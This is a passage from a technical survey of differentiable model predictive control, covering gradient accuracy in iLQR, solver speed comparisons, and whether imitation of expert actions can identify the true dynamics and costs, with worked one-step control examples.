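For nonlinear dynamics, iterative LQR (iLQR) solves a series of LQR problems, each with a linear approximation of the dynamics around the latest trajectory. The solver has reached a fixed point when another round no longer changes the trajectory. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* differentiates the last LQR problem as above. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the gradients from that problem's matrices to the parameters that produced them, such as a pendulum's mass and length.

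Dinev, Mastalli and colleagues (2022) showed in *Differentiable Optimal Control via Differential Dynamic Programming* that this procedure is not exact at a fixed point in general, although the earlier paper described it as exact. The linear approximation includes the slope of the dynamics but not their curvature, which is how the slope changes. The solver can find the correct plan without the curvature, but the plan's derivative depends on it.

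For example, suppose the cost is still u² + y², but the dynamics are y = x + u + u²/4, with x = 2.75. The best action is u = −1, which gives y = 2. The derivative of the best action with respect to x is −0.22. At u = −1, the slope of the dynamics with respect to the action is 0.5, and the last LQR problem treats this slope as constant. Differentiating that problem gives −0.4, almost twice the true derivative, even though the solver has found the best action.

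Dinev and colleagues measured this error on simulated pendulums, using gradients from unrolling as the reference. For a single pendulum and a pure imitation loss, the iLQR gradients differed from the reference in size, but their sign was correct in all 100 samples. They were also zero at the true parameters, because ∇ℓ is zero when the planned actions match the expert's, regardless of the curvature the solver leaves out. For a double pendulum, with a penalty on joint speed added to the loss, 18 of 100 gradients had the wrong sign.

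A third experiment optimized the link lengths of a Kinova robot arm so that it could reach a target with as little joint movement as possible. Gradient descent diverged with the iLQR gradients but converged in fewer than five iterations when the curvature was included. Omitting the curvature is therefore less harmful for exact imitation than for other objectives. When the learner cannot match the expert exactly, the loss gradient does not vanish and imitation loses this advantage.

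The fix is to plan with the approximation and compute the curvature once, for the gradient. *MPC4RL* (2025), a software package for reinforcement learning with model predictive control (MPC), does this. Frey and colleagues built the same separation into acados, an established control solver. In one of their tests, gradients computed without the curvature were "completely off". In *Differentiable Model Predictive Control on the GPU*, Adabag, Greiff and colleagues (2026) accept the error and leave the curvature out, because second derivatives can take a lot of computation and the simpler method works well in many applications.

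### Unrolling and solvers that stop early

Backpropagating through an unrolled solver takes memory and time in proportion to the number of iterations. Implicit differentiation needs only the final solution and one more LQR solve, which can reuse most of the work from the last iteration. In the timing tests of *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control*, the implicit backward pass took almost no time by comparison.

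iLQR can take many iterations to converge. Baumgärtner, Messerer and Diehl (2023) proved in *Local Convergence Behaviour of Generalized Gauss-Newton Multiple Shooting* that it converges at a linear rate, meaning that each iteration near the solution multiplies the error by a roughly constant factor. In the example with x = 2.75, that factor is 0.8, so reducing the error to a thousandth takes about 31 iterations.

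Implicit differentiation, however, relies on the KKT conditions holding. If the solver stops before they hold, the formula describes how the optimum would move, but the network's output is not the optimum. Starting from u = 0, iLQR produces −1.375 and then −0.65 on its way to −1. If it stops at −0.65, its output rises by 0.24 per unit increase in x, because the remaining error also depends on x. The implicit formula gives −0.26 at this point, even with the curvature included, so a gradient step based on it would go in the wrong direction.

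Unrolling gives the correct +0.24, and its answer approaches the true −0.22 as the number of iterations grows. It also accounts for curvature automatically, because it differentiates through each linear approximation's dependence on the previous one. But when the solver stops early, unrolling gives the gradient of the unfinished computation. Training can then settle on dynamics that produce good actions after two solver iterations but worse ones after twenty.

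Early stopping is common when a neural network supplies the dynamics. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* warns that iLQR then often fails to reach a fixed point, or that none exists, and that its method usually gives wrong gradients when this happens. A likely reason is that a neural network's slopes can change sharply over short distances, so each new approximation sends the solver somewhere else. The paper's experiments with learned dynamics avoided most of this difficulty because the learner already had the correct equations of a pendulum or a cart and only had to fit a few physical constants.

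A solver can also converge more or less closely. *TurboMPC* (Bravo-Palacios, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared its implicit gradients with finite differences on 100 linear problems with limits on the actions. Finite differences estimate a gradient by changing each parameter slightly and solving again. The implicit gradients became more accurate as the solver's error tolerance shrank, and the researchers recommend a tolerance of about 10⁻⁵ for accurate gradients. A looser tolerance of 10⁻³ is enough for controlling a machine, where only the action matters.

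### Limits on the actions

Motors have a maximum force, so realistic problems limit each action to a range. If the planned action is at its limit, a small change in the model leaves it there. In the one-step linear example, restricting u to between −0.8 and 0.8 changes the best action from −1 to −0.8, and its derivatives with respect to a and b both become zero. In a longer plan, the second LQR problem fixes δu at zero for each action at its limit and solves for the others. A planned action at the wrong limit therefore gives no direct signal for correcting the model, so the correction has to come from other steps or starting states.

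The gradient also jumps when an action reaches its limit. Frey and colleagues illustrate this by choosing z between −1 and 1 to minimise (z − θ²)². The solution is θ² until θ reaches 1, and 1 from then on. Its derivative rises to 2 as θ approaches 1, is undefined at θ = 1, and is 0 after that.

Their remedy is a logarithmic barrier, a cost that grows without bound as an action approaches its limit. This keeps the planner's actions slightly inside their limits and makes its solution change smoothly. A stronger barrier gives a smoother gradient but changes the problem more. Zhang, Schwan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM*, tested this on a point moving along a line with limited acceleration. They placed the target out of reach, so that the limits mattered, and learned a single cost weight. Gradient descent stalled with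 no barrier or a weak one, but with a strong enough barrier it reached the best weight, 1.1, from starting values of both 0.1 and 10.

### Other routes to a trainable controller

Path integral control plans by sampling. It tries many random variations of an action sequence, predicts each outcome with the dynamics model, and averages the sequences, giving much more weight to those with low cost. *Path Integral Networks* (Okada, Aoshima and Rigazio, 2017) implemented this procedure as a recurrent network and trained both the dynamics and the cost by backpropagation through its iterations. The network imitated demonstrations for a linear system and a pendulum swing-up. It needs no linear approximation, but the memory required for unrolling is multiplied by the number of sampled trajectories. *Acceleration of Gradient-based Path Integral Method* (2017) added momentum to the updates and kept the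 same training method.

*Pontryagin Differentiable Programming* (2019) starts from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that every optimal trajectory satisfies. For problems in discrete time, these correspond to the KKT conditions above, and the principle's "costates" play the role of the multipliers λₜ. Differentiating the conditions leads, as before, to a linear control problem. Dinev and colleagues regard their method as a counterpart that computes the derivatives through the value function. According to Frey and colleagues, the Pontryagin method applies only to problems without limits on states or actions.

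*DiffTORI* (2024) uses trajectory optimisation, the search for a low-cost sequence of states and actions, as the policy itself. It learns both the cost and the dynamics through the optimiser, from inputs such as camera images and point clouds. It aims to address "objective mismatch", where a model trained for accurate prediction may not be the best one for control. In reinforcement learning, DiffTORI therefore trains the dynamics directly to improve task performance. It outperformed earlier methods across 15 reinforcement learning tasks and 35 imitation tasks. Those scores are evidence that it produces good actions, but they don't show that its dynamics are accurate.

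### Faster solvers

The planner must solve an optimisation problem for each training example, so its speed limits how much data a network can learn from. The usual baseline is mpc.pytorch, the code released with the 2018 paper. Frey and colleagues compared it with their differentiable version of acados and with cvxpygen, a tool that generates code for convex problems. The table gives the time in milliseconds to solve 128 LQR problems with limits on the actions and compute the gradients. The standard problem has 8 state variables, 4 action variables and 20 steps.

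| Problem | acados | mpc.pytorch | cvxpygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21.0 | 102 | 329 |
| Tight limits on actions | 23.4 | 1,793 | 1,239 |
| 100 steps | 68.2 | 828 | 2,268 |
| 16 state and 8 action variables | 40.7 | 153 | 856 |

Tight limits make mpc.pytorch almost 18 times slower but barely affect acados. Unlike mpc.pytorch, the acados version also accepts limits on states, such as the edge of a road. However, it runs only on ordinary processors (CPUs), while neural networks usually train on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of calculations at once.

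The backward sweep of LQR is poorly suited to a GPU because each time step depends on the one after it. Adabag and colleagues replaced the sweep with an iterative method that works on all time steps at once. Their solver, DiffMPC, ran more than four times as fast as mpc.pytorch and two other differentiable solvers, but it cannot handle limits on states or actions. TurboMPC can handle both kinds of limit, and Bravo-Palacios and colleagues report that it is up to 15 times faster than acados and 58 times faster than mpc.pytorch.

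Those two figures come from tests with the loose tolerance of 10⁻³. The advantage is smaller at 10⁻⁵, the tolerance that the same researchers recommend for accurate gradients. With 1,024 problems at once and tight limits on the actions, TurboMPC's backward pass was 3.6 times faster than acados's at 10⁻³ but only 2.0 times faster at 10⁻⁵.

SmoothedTurboMPC, which Zhang and colleagues released in November 2026, adds the logarithmic barrier to TurboMPC with almost no loss of speed. On a batch of 1,024 problems, it was 13.9 times faster than acados and 7.1 times faster than mpc.pytorch, again at a tolerance of 10⁻³. On a single problem, acados was twice as fast, which matters for a robot that plans only its own next move. Complete training runs, which include work outside the solver, were 3.5 times faster than with acados and 4.4 times faster than with mpc.pytorch.

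Faster solvers make it practical to train on more data, but they don't affect what can be learned about the dynamics from that data. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to set the cost weights and left the planner's dynamics fixed. They plan to learn both together, and say that how to balance planning performance with "the physical fidelity of the learned model" is an open question.

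## What expert actions can reveal about dynamics and costs

Training a planner by imitation means solving one equation with two unknowns. The network looks for a dynamics model P̂ and a reward r̂ that satisfy

π*(P̂, r̂) = π_E

where π_E is the expert's policy and π*(P̂, r̂) is the policy that the planner computes. The imitation loss measures how far the two sides differ in the states that the expert visited. With unlimited data and perfect training, the network ends up with some pair that solves the equation. Whether that pair describes the world depends on how many other pairs solve it too.

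In the five-cell corridor, many combinations of rewards and transitions probably fit the expert's actions. A general reward table for five cells and two actions has 10 entries. The transition table has 40 free entries, four for each cell and action, because the five probabilities must add up to 1. The expert supplies only one choice per cell.

### The dispute over the name

Classical IRL solves the same equation with P̂ fixed at the true dynamics, so only the reward is unknown. Tamar and colleagues call VINs "fundamentally different" from IRL for this reason. But in the first version of their paper, they warned that the learned weights may be very different from the true transitions. They described the result as learned reward shaping and said that exact IRL is impossible without the dynamics.

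Other researchers call much the same construction IRL. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) treats the case where both rewards and dynamics are unknown as a new class of IRL problem. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) puts a VIN inside an IRL algorithm. The algorithm gives the VIN a map and a candidate reward, compares its policy with the demonstrator's, and uses gradient descent to adjust the reward, the VIN's weights or both.

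Both sides agree on the mathematics but define IRL differently. A VIN that learns its transitions falls outside IRL if the definition requires known transitions, but it solves a harder version of the same problem if IRL means explaining behaviour by a reward. When judging a trained network, it is more useful to ask which unknowns the designer left the network to learn, because a planner that learns both the dynamics and the reward can compensate for errors in one by changing the other.

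### A reward that fits every dynamics model

That trade has no limit if the reward can be any function of the state and action. Give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the expert's action and 0 otherwise. No policy can collect more than 1 per step, so the total discounted reward from any state is at most

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

The expert's policy collects 1 at every step, so it reaches this maximum. An agent that deviates at some step gets 0 for that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards, so its return from that step on is at least 1 below the maximum. With γ = 0.9, the expert's action is worth 10 in every state and any other action is worth at most 9, so the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

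This proof holds for any dynamics, including the true dynamics, reversed dynamics, and a model in which every action leaves the agent where it is. So if the reward is unrestricted, expert choices contain no information about the dynamics, however many we collect.

A network trained only to imitate can learn values that differ from those of the original problem. Under the reward just described, every state is worth 10, whereas the true values in the corridor rise towards the goal. Zhao and colleagues write that differentiable planning ensures that the learned values are equivalent to those of the original problem, which is too strong a claim for such a network.

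An expert who sometimes takes worse actions reveals more, because the frequencies show how close the alternatives are. Much of the IRL literature assumes that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here V(s) is the logarithm of Σ exp Q(s,a), a smooth version of the maximum. Since Q(s,a) is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, rearranging gives

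r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates a theorem based on this relation. For any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and for any function V, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal with V as its values. If V is zero everywhere, that reward is r(s,a) = log π(a|s), which does not depend on the dynamics. Therefore, even knowing the expert's exact action probabilities does not rule out any transition table.

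A VIN can't fully exploit this freedom. In the grid experiment, two convolutional layers compute the reward at each cell from only a small patch around it, but the right move often depends on a goal on the other side of the map. These layers cannot compute the whole route, so the repeated value updates have to carry information about the goal across the map. A larger reward network could compute more of the route itself, and the expert data would not prevent this.

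The reward is also ambiguous when the planning algorithm is not fixed. Shah and colleagues describe a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that every reward fits the demonstrations if the algorithm can be any function from rewards to policies. For example, the algorithm could ignore the reward and always return the demonstrator's policy. Even among planners that use the reward, maximising a reward r and minimising −r produce the same behaviour. A VIN always maximises, but the sign of its reward map is still ambiguous. Reversing the signs of both the map and the reward kernels leaves every Q-value unchanged, so a person reading the map has to check the kernels too.

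### What IRL can recover when the dynamics are known

Fixing the dynamics removes most of the freedom, but one free number per state remains because each choice of V in the formula for r(s,a) gives a different reward. The term that varies has the form of potential-based shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s'. In the discounted sum of rewards along a route, the potentials cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, provided that the discounted potential vanishes at the end. Every policy starts from the same state, so their ranking does not change.

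In Murphy's column of five cells, the three middle cells have the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1 from top to bottom. Using these values as potentials, with 0 at both ends, makes the reward 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 for moving down from the middle cell and 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 for moving up. In the other cells too, the right move earns 0 and the wrong one earns a negative amount. A planner that looks one step ahead now finds the best route, which is why shaping can help a network with too few iterations.

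The shaped reward is less useful if the dynamics change. Suppose the network stores a shaped reward for each cell and action, and the controls then swap, so that "up" moves the agent down. A planner given the new transition table and the original reward at the bottom would switch to "up". If it used the stored shaped reward instead, it would still choose "down" everywhere, because "down" earns 0 at each step and no action earns more. Shaping preserves the best policy only under the dynamics used to compute it, so a reward learned by imitation can work perfectly in training and fail after someone corrects the dynamics.

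### A known cost may not be enough

In the opposite case, with a known cost and unknown dynamics, many different dynamics can still fit the expert's actions, although the problem looks easier because the reward can no longer compensate for errors in the dynamics. The one-step control problem from the last section is an example. The controller starts at x and chooses u to minimize u² plus the square of the next state, ax + bu. Its best action is −abx/(1 + b²).

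| Model | Best action with one decision | Predicted next state | Best first action with two decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | −0.5x | 0.5x | −0.6x |
| a = 1.25, b = 0.5 | −0.5x | 1.0x | −0.9x |
| a = 1.25, b = 2 | −0.5x | 0.25x | −0.525x |

With one decision, the three models give the same action for every x, but their predictions of the next state differ by up to a factor of four. A strong push isn't worth the effort at b = 0.5 and isn't needed at b = 2. Every other model on the curve a = 0.5(b + 1/b) also gives this action. The stalled training run in the last section ended on a curve of this kind.

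Adding a second decision separates the three models. The cost now covers the effort and the resulting state at both steps. The lowest cost of the final step is a²/(1 + b²) times the square of its starting state. Adding this to the direct cost of that state gives the state a total weight w of 1.5, 2.25 or 1.3125, and the best first action is −wabx/(1 + wb²). The actions in the last column differ because an early push reduces later cost by a different amount in each model.

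How much this helps depends on which of the expert's actions are recorded. If the data include both actions, −0.6x and then −0.5 times the new state, the only solutions are a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. The second solution predicts the next state with the wrong sign, but a longer horizon won't reveal the error because the cost squares the state. If the expert plans two steps, takes the first and then replans, the data contain only first actions. This again gives one equation for two unknowns, and a model with a ≈ 1.41 and b = 2 also produces −0.6x.

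### Estimating both at once

Herman and colleagues wrote the joint problem as a likelihood, the probability of the recorded data under the model. They distinguish the real dynamics P from P_A, the dynamics that the expert believes in. The logarithm of the likelihood, leaving out the starting state, is

Σ [ log π(a|s; r, P_A) + log P(s'|s,a) ]

The first term scores the expert's actions and depends on the reward and the expert's beliefs. The second scores the observed next states, as system identification does. A differentiable planner trained only by imitation uses just the first term, so it fits r and P_A, and P does not appear in its loss.

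The two terms can complement each other in the one-step controller. The expert always plays −0.5x, so its recorded transitions determine only the combination a − 0.5b. If the next state is 0.5x, then a − 0.5b = 0.5, which many pairs satisfy. The actions add the condition ab/(1 + b²) = 0.5. Together, the two equations give a = b = 1 and exclude the mirror image, a = b = −1.

This works because the cost is known. If the effort weight is unknown along with a and b, the model a = 1.5, b = 2 with an effort weight of 2 reproduces both the actions and the next states. But when there is no push at x = 1, this model predicts a next state of 1.5, while the true next state is 1.

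Herman and colleagues tested their method on a navigation task built from a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in the forest. They assumed that the expert knew the true dynamics (P_A = P), so the method could fit one transition table to both the expert's actions and the observed next states. Its transition estimates were more accurate than estimates from the observed transitions alone. The learned reward and dynamics also transferred better to a second image than those of two other IRL methods.

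The experiment shows that expert actions can add information about the dynamics, but its setup made learning easier. The learner observed next states, and its reward had only two adjustable weights. It also had only 45 transition parameters, because all forest cells shared one set and all open cells shared another. Learning the dynamics is much harder for a planner that has a flexible reward and doesn't observe next states.

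*A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that when reward and dynamics are fitted together, the gradients can make the expert's action look better by raising its reward or by changing the dynamics so that the action leads to better states. Without a further constraint on the two, one cannot tell from the data whether the reward is truly high or the model has learned "falsely optimistic dynamics". The paper recommends regularisation, an extra term in the loss that favours some solutions over others.

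*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) assumes known rewards and estimates only a person's beliefs about the dynamics, which makes the problem easier. They note that their algorithm can in principle work with unknown rewards, but that the correct dynamics are then usually too difficult to learn. In a grid simulation, they compared their algorithm with a variant of Herman's method that learned rewards and beliefs together. The joint method did better than random but much worse than learning the beliefs first, from tasks with known rewards.

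They also studied 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, where the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The dynamics that best explained their actions ran slower than the real game. The researchers then built an assistant that used these slower dynamics to work out where a player expected an input to lead, and chose the action that would lead there in the real game. Players' success rate rose significantly with its help.

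The model was useful because it differed from the real game. An expert's actions depend on the dynamics the expert planned with, so a learner that recovers those dynamics perfectly also inherits the expert's mistakes. The grid experiments avoid this problem because their expert is an algorithm that plans on the true map.

### Why a wrong model can still be optimal

The wrong dynamics discussed so far were possible because the data could not rule them out. Gros and Zanon (2019) proved a stronger result in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*: a planner with the wrong dynamics can still produce the best possible policy for the real system if its cost is changed to compensate.

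Let V*(s) be the lowest achievable cost from state s in the real system. Q*(s,a) is the cost of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. Gros and Zanon replace the cost of each step with

L̂(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ E[V*(ŝ')]

where ŝ' is the next state according to the wrong model and E is the average over its predictions. At the end of its horizon, the planner adds V* of the final state. With a one-step horizon, the planner adds γE[V*(ŝ')] to L̂. The two terms cancel and leave Q*(s,a), the true cost of the action.

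For longer horizons, the proof splits Q*(s,a) into V*(s) and the advantage A*(s,a), which is the extra cost of taking a instead of the best action. The V* terms cancel from one step to the next, as they do in potential-based shaping, leaving V* at the start plus the discounted advantages along the predicted route. An advantage is never negative and is zero for the best action, so the real system's optimal policy gives the lowest total, wherever the model predicts that the actions lead. This is the same mechanism as the reward of 1 for every expert action, with a shaping term that also makes the values correct.

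In the one-step example with a = b = 1, take a model in which pushing has no effect and the next state is always x. The formula gives a modified cost of

u² + (x + u)² − x² = 2u² + 2xu

Adding the predicted final cost x² and minimising gives u = −0.5x, the correct action. The term 2xu lowers the cost of pushing against the current position, and it encodes the effect of a push, which the model should have captured. The quadratic cost matrix of a differentiable LQR planner can include such a term, so training can store information about the dynamics in the costs.

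The theorem's main condition is that, under the optimal policy, the model's predicted states must have a finite expected value of V*. If the model predicts that the best action drives a car off the road, and leaving the road has infinite cost, then no finite adjustment can make the planner choose that action. Computing L̂ requires Q*, the solution to the original problem, so Gros and Zanon propose learning the cost by reinforcement learning instead. The theorem doesn't guarantee that imitation will arrive at this cost, but it shows that a perfect policy is no evidence of correct dynamics when the cost can adapt.

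Fixing the true reward leaves the dynamics less freedom, but they still don't have to be accurate. Grimm and colleagues' principle of value equivalence accepts any model that gives the right Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions. A correct policy requires even less. *Optimality Conditions for Model Predictive Control* (Anand, Kordabad and colleagues, 2024) proves a necessary and sufficient condition for every action the planner may choose to be truly optimal. The model's advantage must be at least α(A*), where A* is the true advantage and α is some increasing function with α(0) = 0. An action that is worse than optimal in reality must therefore also look worse than optimal in the model, but the model may misjudge how much worse it is.

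The three one-step models satisfy this condition. If the first is the true system, deviating from the best action raises the cost by 2(u + 0.5x)². The other two predict increases of 1.25(u + 0.5x)² and 5(u + 0.5x)², so they get the size of the increase wrong but give the same best action.

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, give a two-sided version of the condition, and a simpler one that is sufficient but not necessary:

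E[V*(s')] − E[V*(ŝ')] = Δ for every state and action

The model may predict the wrong next state as long as the average value of its predictions is off by the same amount Δ everywhere. The one-step models don't meet this simpler condition but still produce the right action, so the condition excludes some models that would work.

A model with no randomness can therefore be optimal for a random system. It has to predict a state whose value equals the average value of the real outcomes, and this is often not the average outcome. A simulated battery illustrates the difference. Its charge lies between 0 and 1, the agent buys or sells up to 0.25 per step, and random consumption shifts the charge. Buying a unit costs twice what selling one earns, and leaving the allowed range brings a high penalty. A planner that used the average next charge chose clearly different actions from the optimal policy,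 because good plans run the battery down to its lower limit, where random drops matter, and the average leaves those drops out.

With a different reward and larger random shifts, they computed optimal models directly from the simpler condition. With Δ = 0.11, the model was continuous but curved, although the real battery's average response is a straight line. With Δ = 0.1 it had jumps, and with Δ = 0.15 it gave no prediction for some states. Each of these models would look inaccurate when compared with the battery's average behaviour, but would still lead to the best decisions.

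The effect depends on the task. For LQR problems with random noise, a model that correctly predicts the average next state is already optimal for control. Anand and colleagues argue that such a model is also close to optimal for many tracking tasks, where a controller holds a machine near a target. But an inaccurate model may do equally well in these tasks, so good control still does not show whether the network has learned an accurate one.

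### What narrows the choice

The most direct remedy is to collect next-state data that includes actions the expert avoids. In the one-step controller with an unknown effort weight, transitions under two different pushes from the same nonzero state determine a and b. The expert's action then determines the weight. This is system identification followed by classical inverse reinforcement learning. Because the dynamics and the cost each have their own data, an error in one can no longer be hidden by adjusting the other.

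Restricting the model also reduces the number of solutions. A learner that is given the equations of a pendulum and fits only its mass and length can represent far fewer wrong models than one that fits an unrestricted transition table. For their tasks with continuous states, Reddy and colleagues used models with at most seven parameters, and they said that larger ones would need better regularisation. For discrete actions, they also tested the constraint that a person may be wrong about which action does what but expects only outcomes that some real action could produce. This constraint improved accuracy when the person's beliefs were close to the real dynamics. However, a restriction can also exclude the true dynamics, as a VIN's shared kernel does on maps with walls.

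Restricting the reward helps only if it stops the learner from using a wrong reward to compensate for wrong dynamics. Making the reward depend only on the state prevents the learner from rewarding each expert action directly, but still allows the reversed corridor from the first section, where the reward is at the wrong end. Tying the reward to a visible goal rules out that corridor because the learner can no longer move the reward to the other end.

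Observing experts pursue several goals under the same dynamics further constrains what a model can learn about those dynamics. Reddy and colleagues point out that with a single task, a model can explain the actions by predicting a jump straight to the goal. In the corridor, it might predict that "down" jumps to the bottom and "up" to the top. This model explains an expert heading for either end, but not one heading for the middle cell, because neither action ever reaches it. In Reddy and colleagues' grid simulations, the learned dynamics became more accurate as the number of training tasks grew.

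Observing expert actions for more goals does not always identify the dynamics. If the one-step controller has a target t instead of zero, its best action is b(t − ax)/(1 + b²). Starting from x = 0, the best action is 0.5t under the model with a = b = 1 and 0.4t under the other two, so a new target distinguishes the first model from the others. But the other two give the same action for every target and starting state, because b/(1 + b²) is the same for b = 0.5 and b = 2. From x = 0, the model with b = 0.5 predicts that the push will cover a fifth of the distance to the target, while the model with b = 2 predicts four fifths. Longer plans would distinguish them, as in the two-decision example. The demonstrations therefore need both varied goals and tasks in which the later consequences of an action matter.

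*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that an expert's action probabilities in two sufficiently different environments determine a shared reward up to an added constant. One environment alone leaves one free value per state, but a shared reward must satisfy the equations from both environments, which usually determines those values up to the constant. The constant remains because adding the same amount to every reward changes no decision. In linear-quadratic problems, observing the same expert with two different discount factors is enough.

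*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a case where expert actions in two environments fit a different reward as well as the true one. This happens when one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same new reward. A second environment may therefore add little if actions have nearly the same effects in it as in the first.

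These results on environments assume that the learner is given the transitions in each one, and the method of Reddy and colleagues assumes that it is given the rewards. A planner that learns both from expert actions is given neither. Shah and colleagues make weaker assumptions for a similar purpose. They assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks, and that it either acts close to optimally or has known rewards in some of the tasks. Designers of differentiable planners can also fit the dynamics to observed transitions first and learn the reward afterwards. However, if the model class cannot express the real system, the best-fitting dynamics may lead to worse decisions. For that case, Anand and colleagues suggest adjusting the fitted model by reinforcement learning. This improved performance by about 9% in a simulated house with heat pumps, but the model is no longer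 trained to predict accurately during the adjustment.

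## Experiments that try to recover a known model

Researchers who build the expert themselves know its exact dynamics and cost function, so after training they can measure the model error (the difference between the learned parameters and the true ones) as well as the imitation loss. If the imitation loss is low but the model error is high, the learner has found a wrong model that fits the data. If both are high, training has failed.

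### Linear dynamics with a known cost

The first test in *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* leaves only the dynamics unknown. The expert and the learner are both LQR controllers with three state variables, three actions and a horizon of five steps. They share a cost function and keep every action between −1 and 1. The dynamics are xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, so the learner has to find the 18 numbers in the matrices A and B.

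The researchers started training from eight random guesses. Four runs reached the true dynamics and imitated the expert perfectly. The other four got stuck far from the true dynamics, in local minima where every small change to the dynamics makes the imitation loss worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

The four successes count against the claim that differentiable planners mainly do inverse reinforcement learning. The cost function stayed fixed, so the learner could match the expert only by correcting its dynamics model.

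The four failures are failures of optimisation, because the true dynamics would have given a lower loss than the ones the learner settled on. An engineer who doesn't know the true dynamics can therefore notice the problem by training from several starting points and keeping the run with the lowest loss. This doesn't help with the failures of identifiability in the previous section, where a wrong model fits the expert's actions as well as the true one does. For example, the corridor planner with reversed moves and a misplaced reward already has an imitation loss of zero.

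### What the learner gets to see

The paper describes this test as recovering the dynamics "using only controls", meaning the expert's actions. But the loss it gives for the test compares whole trajectories, which contain states as well as actions. The expert's planned states are the true model's predictions, so a learner trained to match them receives much the same information as in system identification. The paper does not make clear which loss the experiment used. The loss for the pendulum and cart tests below contains only actions.

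Even without the states, the learner gets more information than the expert's behaviour alone would provide, because it has to match the expert's entire planned sequence of actions. That sequence includes later actions that an MPC controller would normally revise before executing.

Extending the one-step example from earlier sections to two decisions shows how much it helps to match all the actions the expert plans, rather than only those it executes. The true model is a = b = 1, and from state x the expert plans the actions −0.6x and then −0.2x. The mirror image a = b = −1 fits the executed actions, but it plans −0.6x and then +0.2x, so the second planned action rules it out. One wrong model remains, with a = 89/34 ≈ 2.62 and b = 1/34 ≈ 0.03. With this model, the planner chooses exactly the same two actions as the expert, but it predicts that the first will leave the system at 2.6x instead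 of 0.4x. A loss that included the planned states would therefore rule this model out. A third decision would also rule it out, because the first planned action would then be −0.62x under the true model and −4x under the wrong one.

### Longer plans recover the dynamics more reliably

East, Gallieri and colleagues (2020) varied the horizon directly in *Infinite-Horizon Differentiable Model Predictive Control*. Their expert controlled a weight on a spring, with limits on its position and on the force. They made seven versions of this system with different damping, four of them unstable without control. The learner knew everything except A, which has four entries here, and trained on the expert's actions at 50 consecutive states. Its starting guess was the true matrix plus random errors of up to 0.5 per entry. With the strongest damping, two of the true entries are only about 0.18 and −0.18,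 so the guesses for them could have the wrong sign.

With horizons of two, three and six steps, this makes 21 combinations. The learner came close to the true dynamics in 19 of them. Both failures occurred with the two-step horizon. Training also converged faster with longer horizons, though East and colleagues say they don't have enough data to be conclusive.

A possible reason is that two planned actions may not determine A uniquely, whereas three normally do. Without the limits on force and position, the expert's action is u = −Kx, where K holds one weight for position and one for speed. Each step multiplies the planned state by M = A − BK, so the planned actions are −Kx, −KMx, −KM²x and so on. Each action supplies two equations. Two actions therefore give four equations for the four unknowns in A, but these equations are nonlinear and may have more than one solution. Three actions give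 K, KM and KM², which are normally enough to compute M, and then A = M + BK. The real test did have these limits, however, and a local minimum could also explain the two failures.

When East and colleagues started the weight from a new position and speed, the controllers with the wrong dynamics still stabilised it but could no longer guarantee that it stayed within its position limits. A test of stability alone would not have revealed the error.

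Doneva and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Implicit Layers*, repeated the spring test without limits and with six-step plans. All five starting guesses, again within 0.5 of the truth, led to a low imitation loss and dynamics close to the true ones. The main text says this test recovers both the dynamics and the cost, but the appendix describes learning only A.

East and colleagues also tried the reverse problem, with known dynamics and an unknown cost. Ten simulated vehicles drove in a line, and the expert brought them to a spacing of 30 metres without letting them get closer than 10. The learner had to find 28 cost weights, 18 for the relative positions and speeds and 10 for the accelerations, starting from random values between 0 and 3. Every learned controller settled at the right spacing without breaking the 10-metre limit, but the weights generally did not converge to the true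 ones. East and colleagues explain that many sets of weights produce the same actions. Doubling every weight, for example, leaves the actions unchanged. In these experiments, the learner recovered unknown dynamics more reliably than an unknown cost.

### Pendulum and cart

*Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* then compares five learners on two standard nonlinear tasks, a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. One learner is an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, with no planner.

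| Learner | What it knows | What it learns | What it must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Neither dynamics nor cost | The action sequence directly | Expert's planned actions |
| System identification | Cost | Dynamics | Observed next states |
| Planner with unknown dynamics | Cost | Dynamics | Expert's planned actions |
| Planner with unknown cost | Dynamics | Cost | Expert's planned actions |
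| Planner with both unknown | Neither dynamics nor cost | Dynamics and cost | Expert's planned actions |

In nearly every case, the planners imitated the expert much better than the LSTM trained on the same data. The planner with unknown dynamics performed as well as system identification, although it was not trained on next states.

The planners started with the correct equations of motion and only had to find the pendulum's mass, length and gravity, or the cart's mass and the pole's mass, length and gravity. Their cost function was a weighted distance to a goal, and only the weights and the goal had to be learned. Even so, learning both at once was unstable, so the researchers alternated between them every ten passes through the data. The LSTM had to learn the whole relation between states and plans from scratch. The comparison therefore shows how useful correct equations are, but gives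 little evidence about whether a planner could discover them from an expert.

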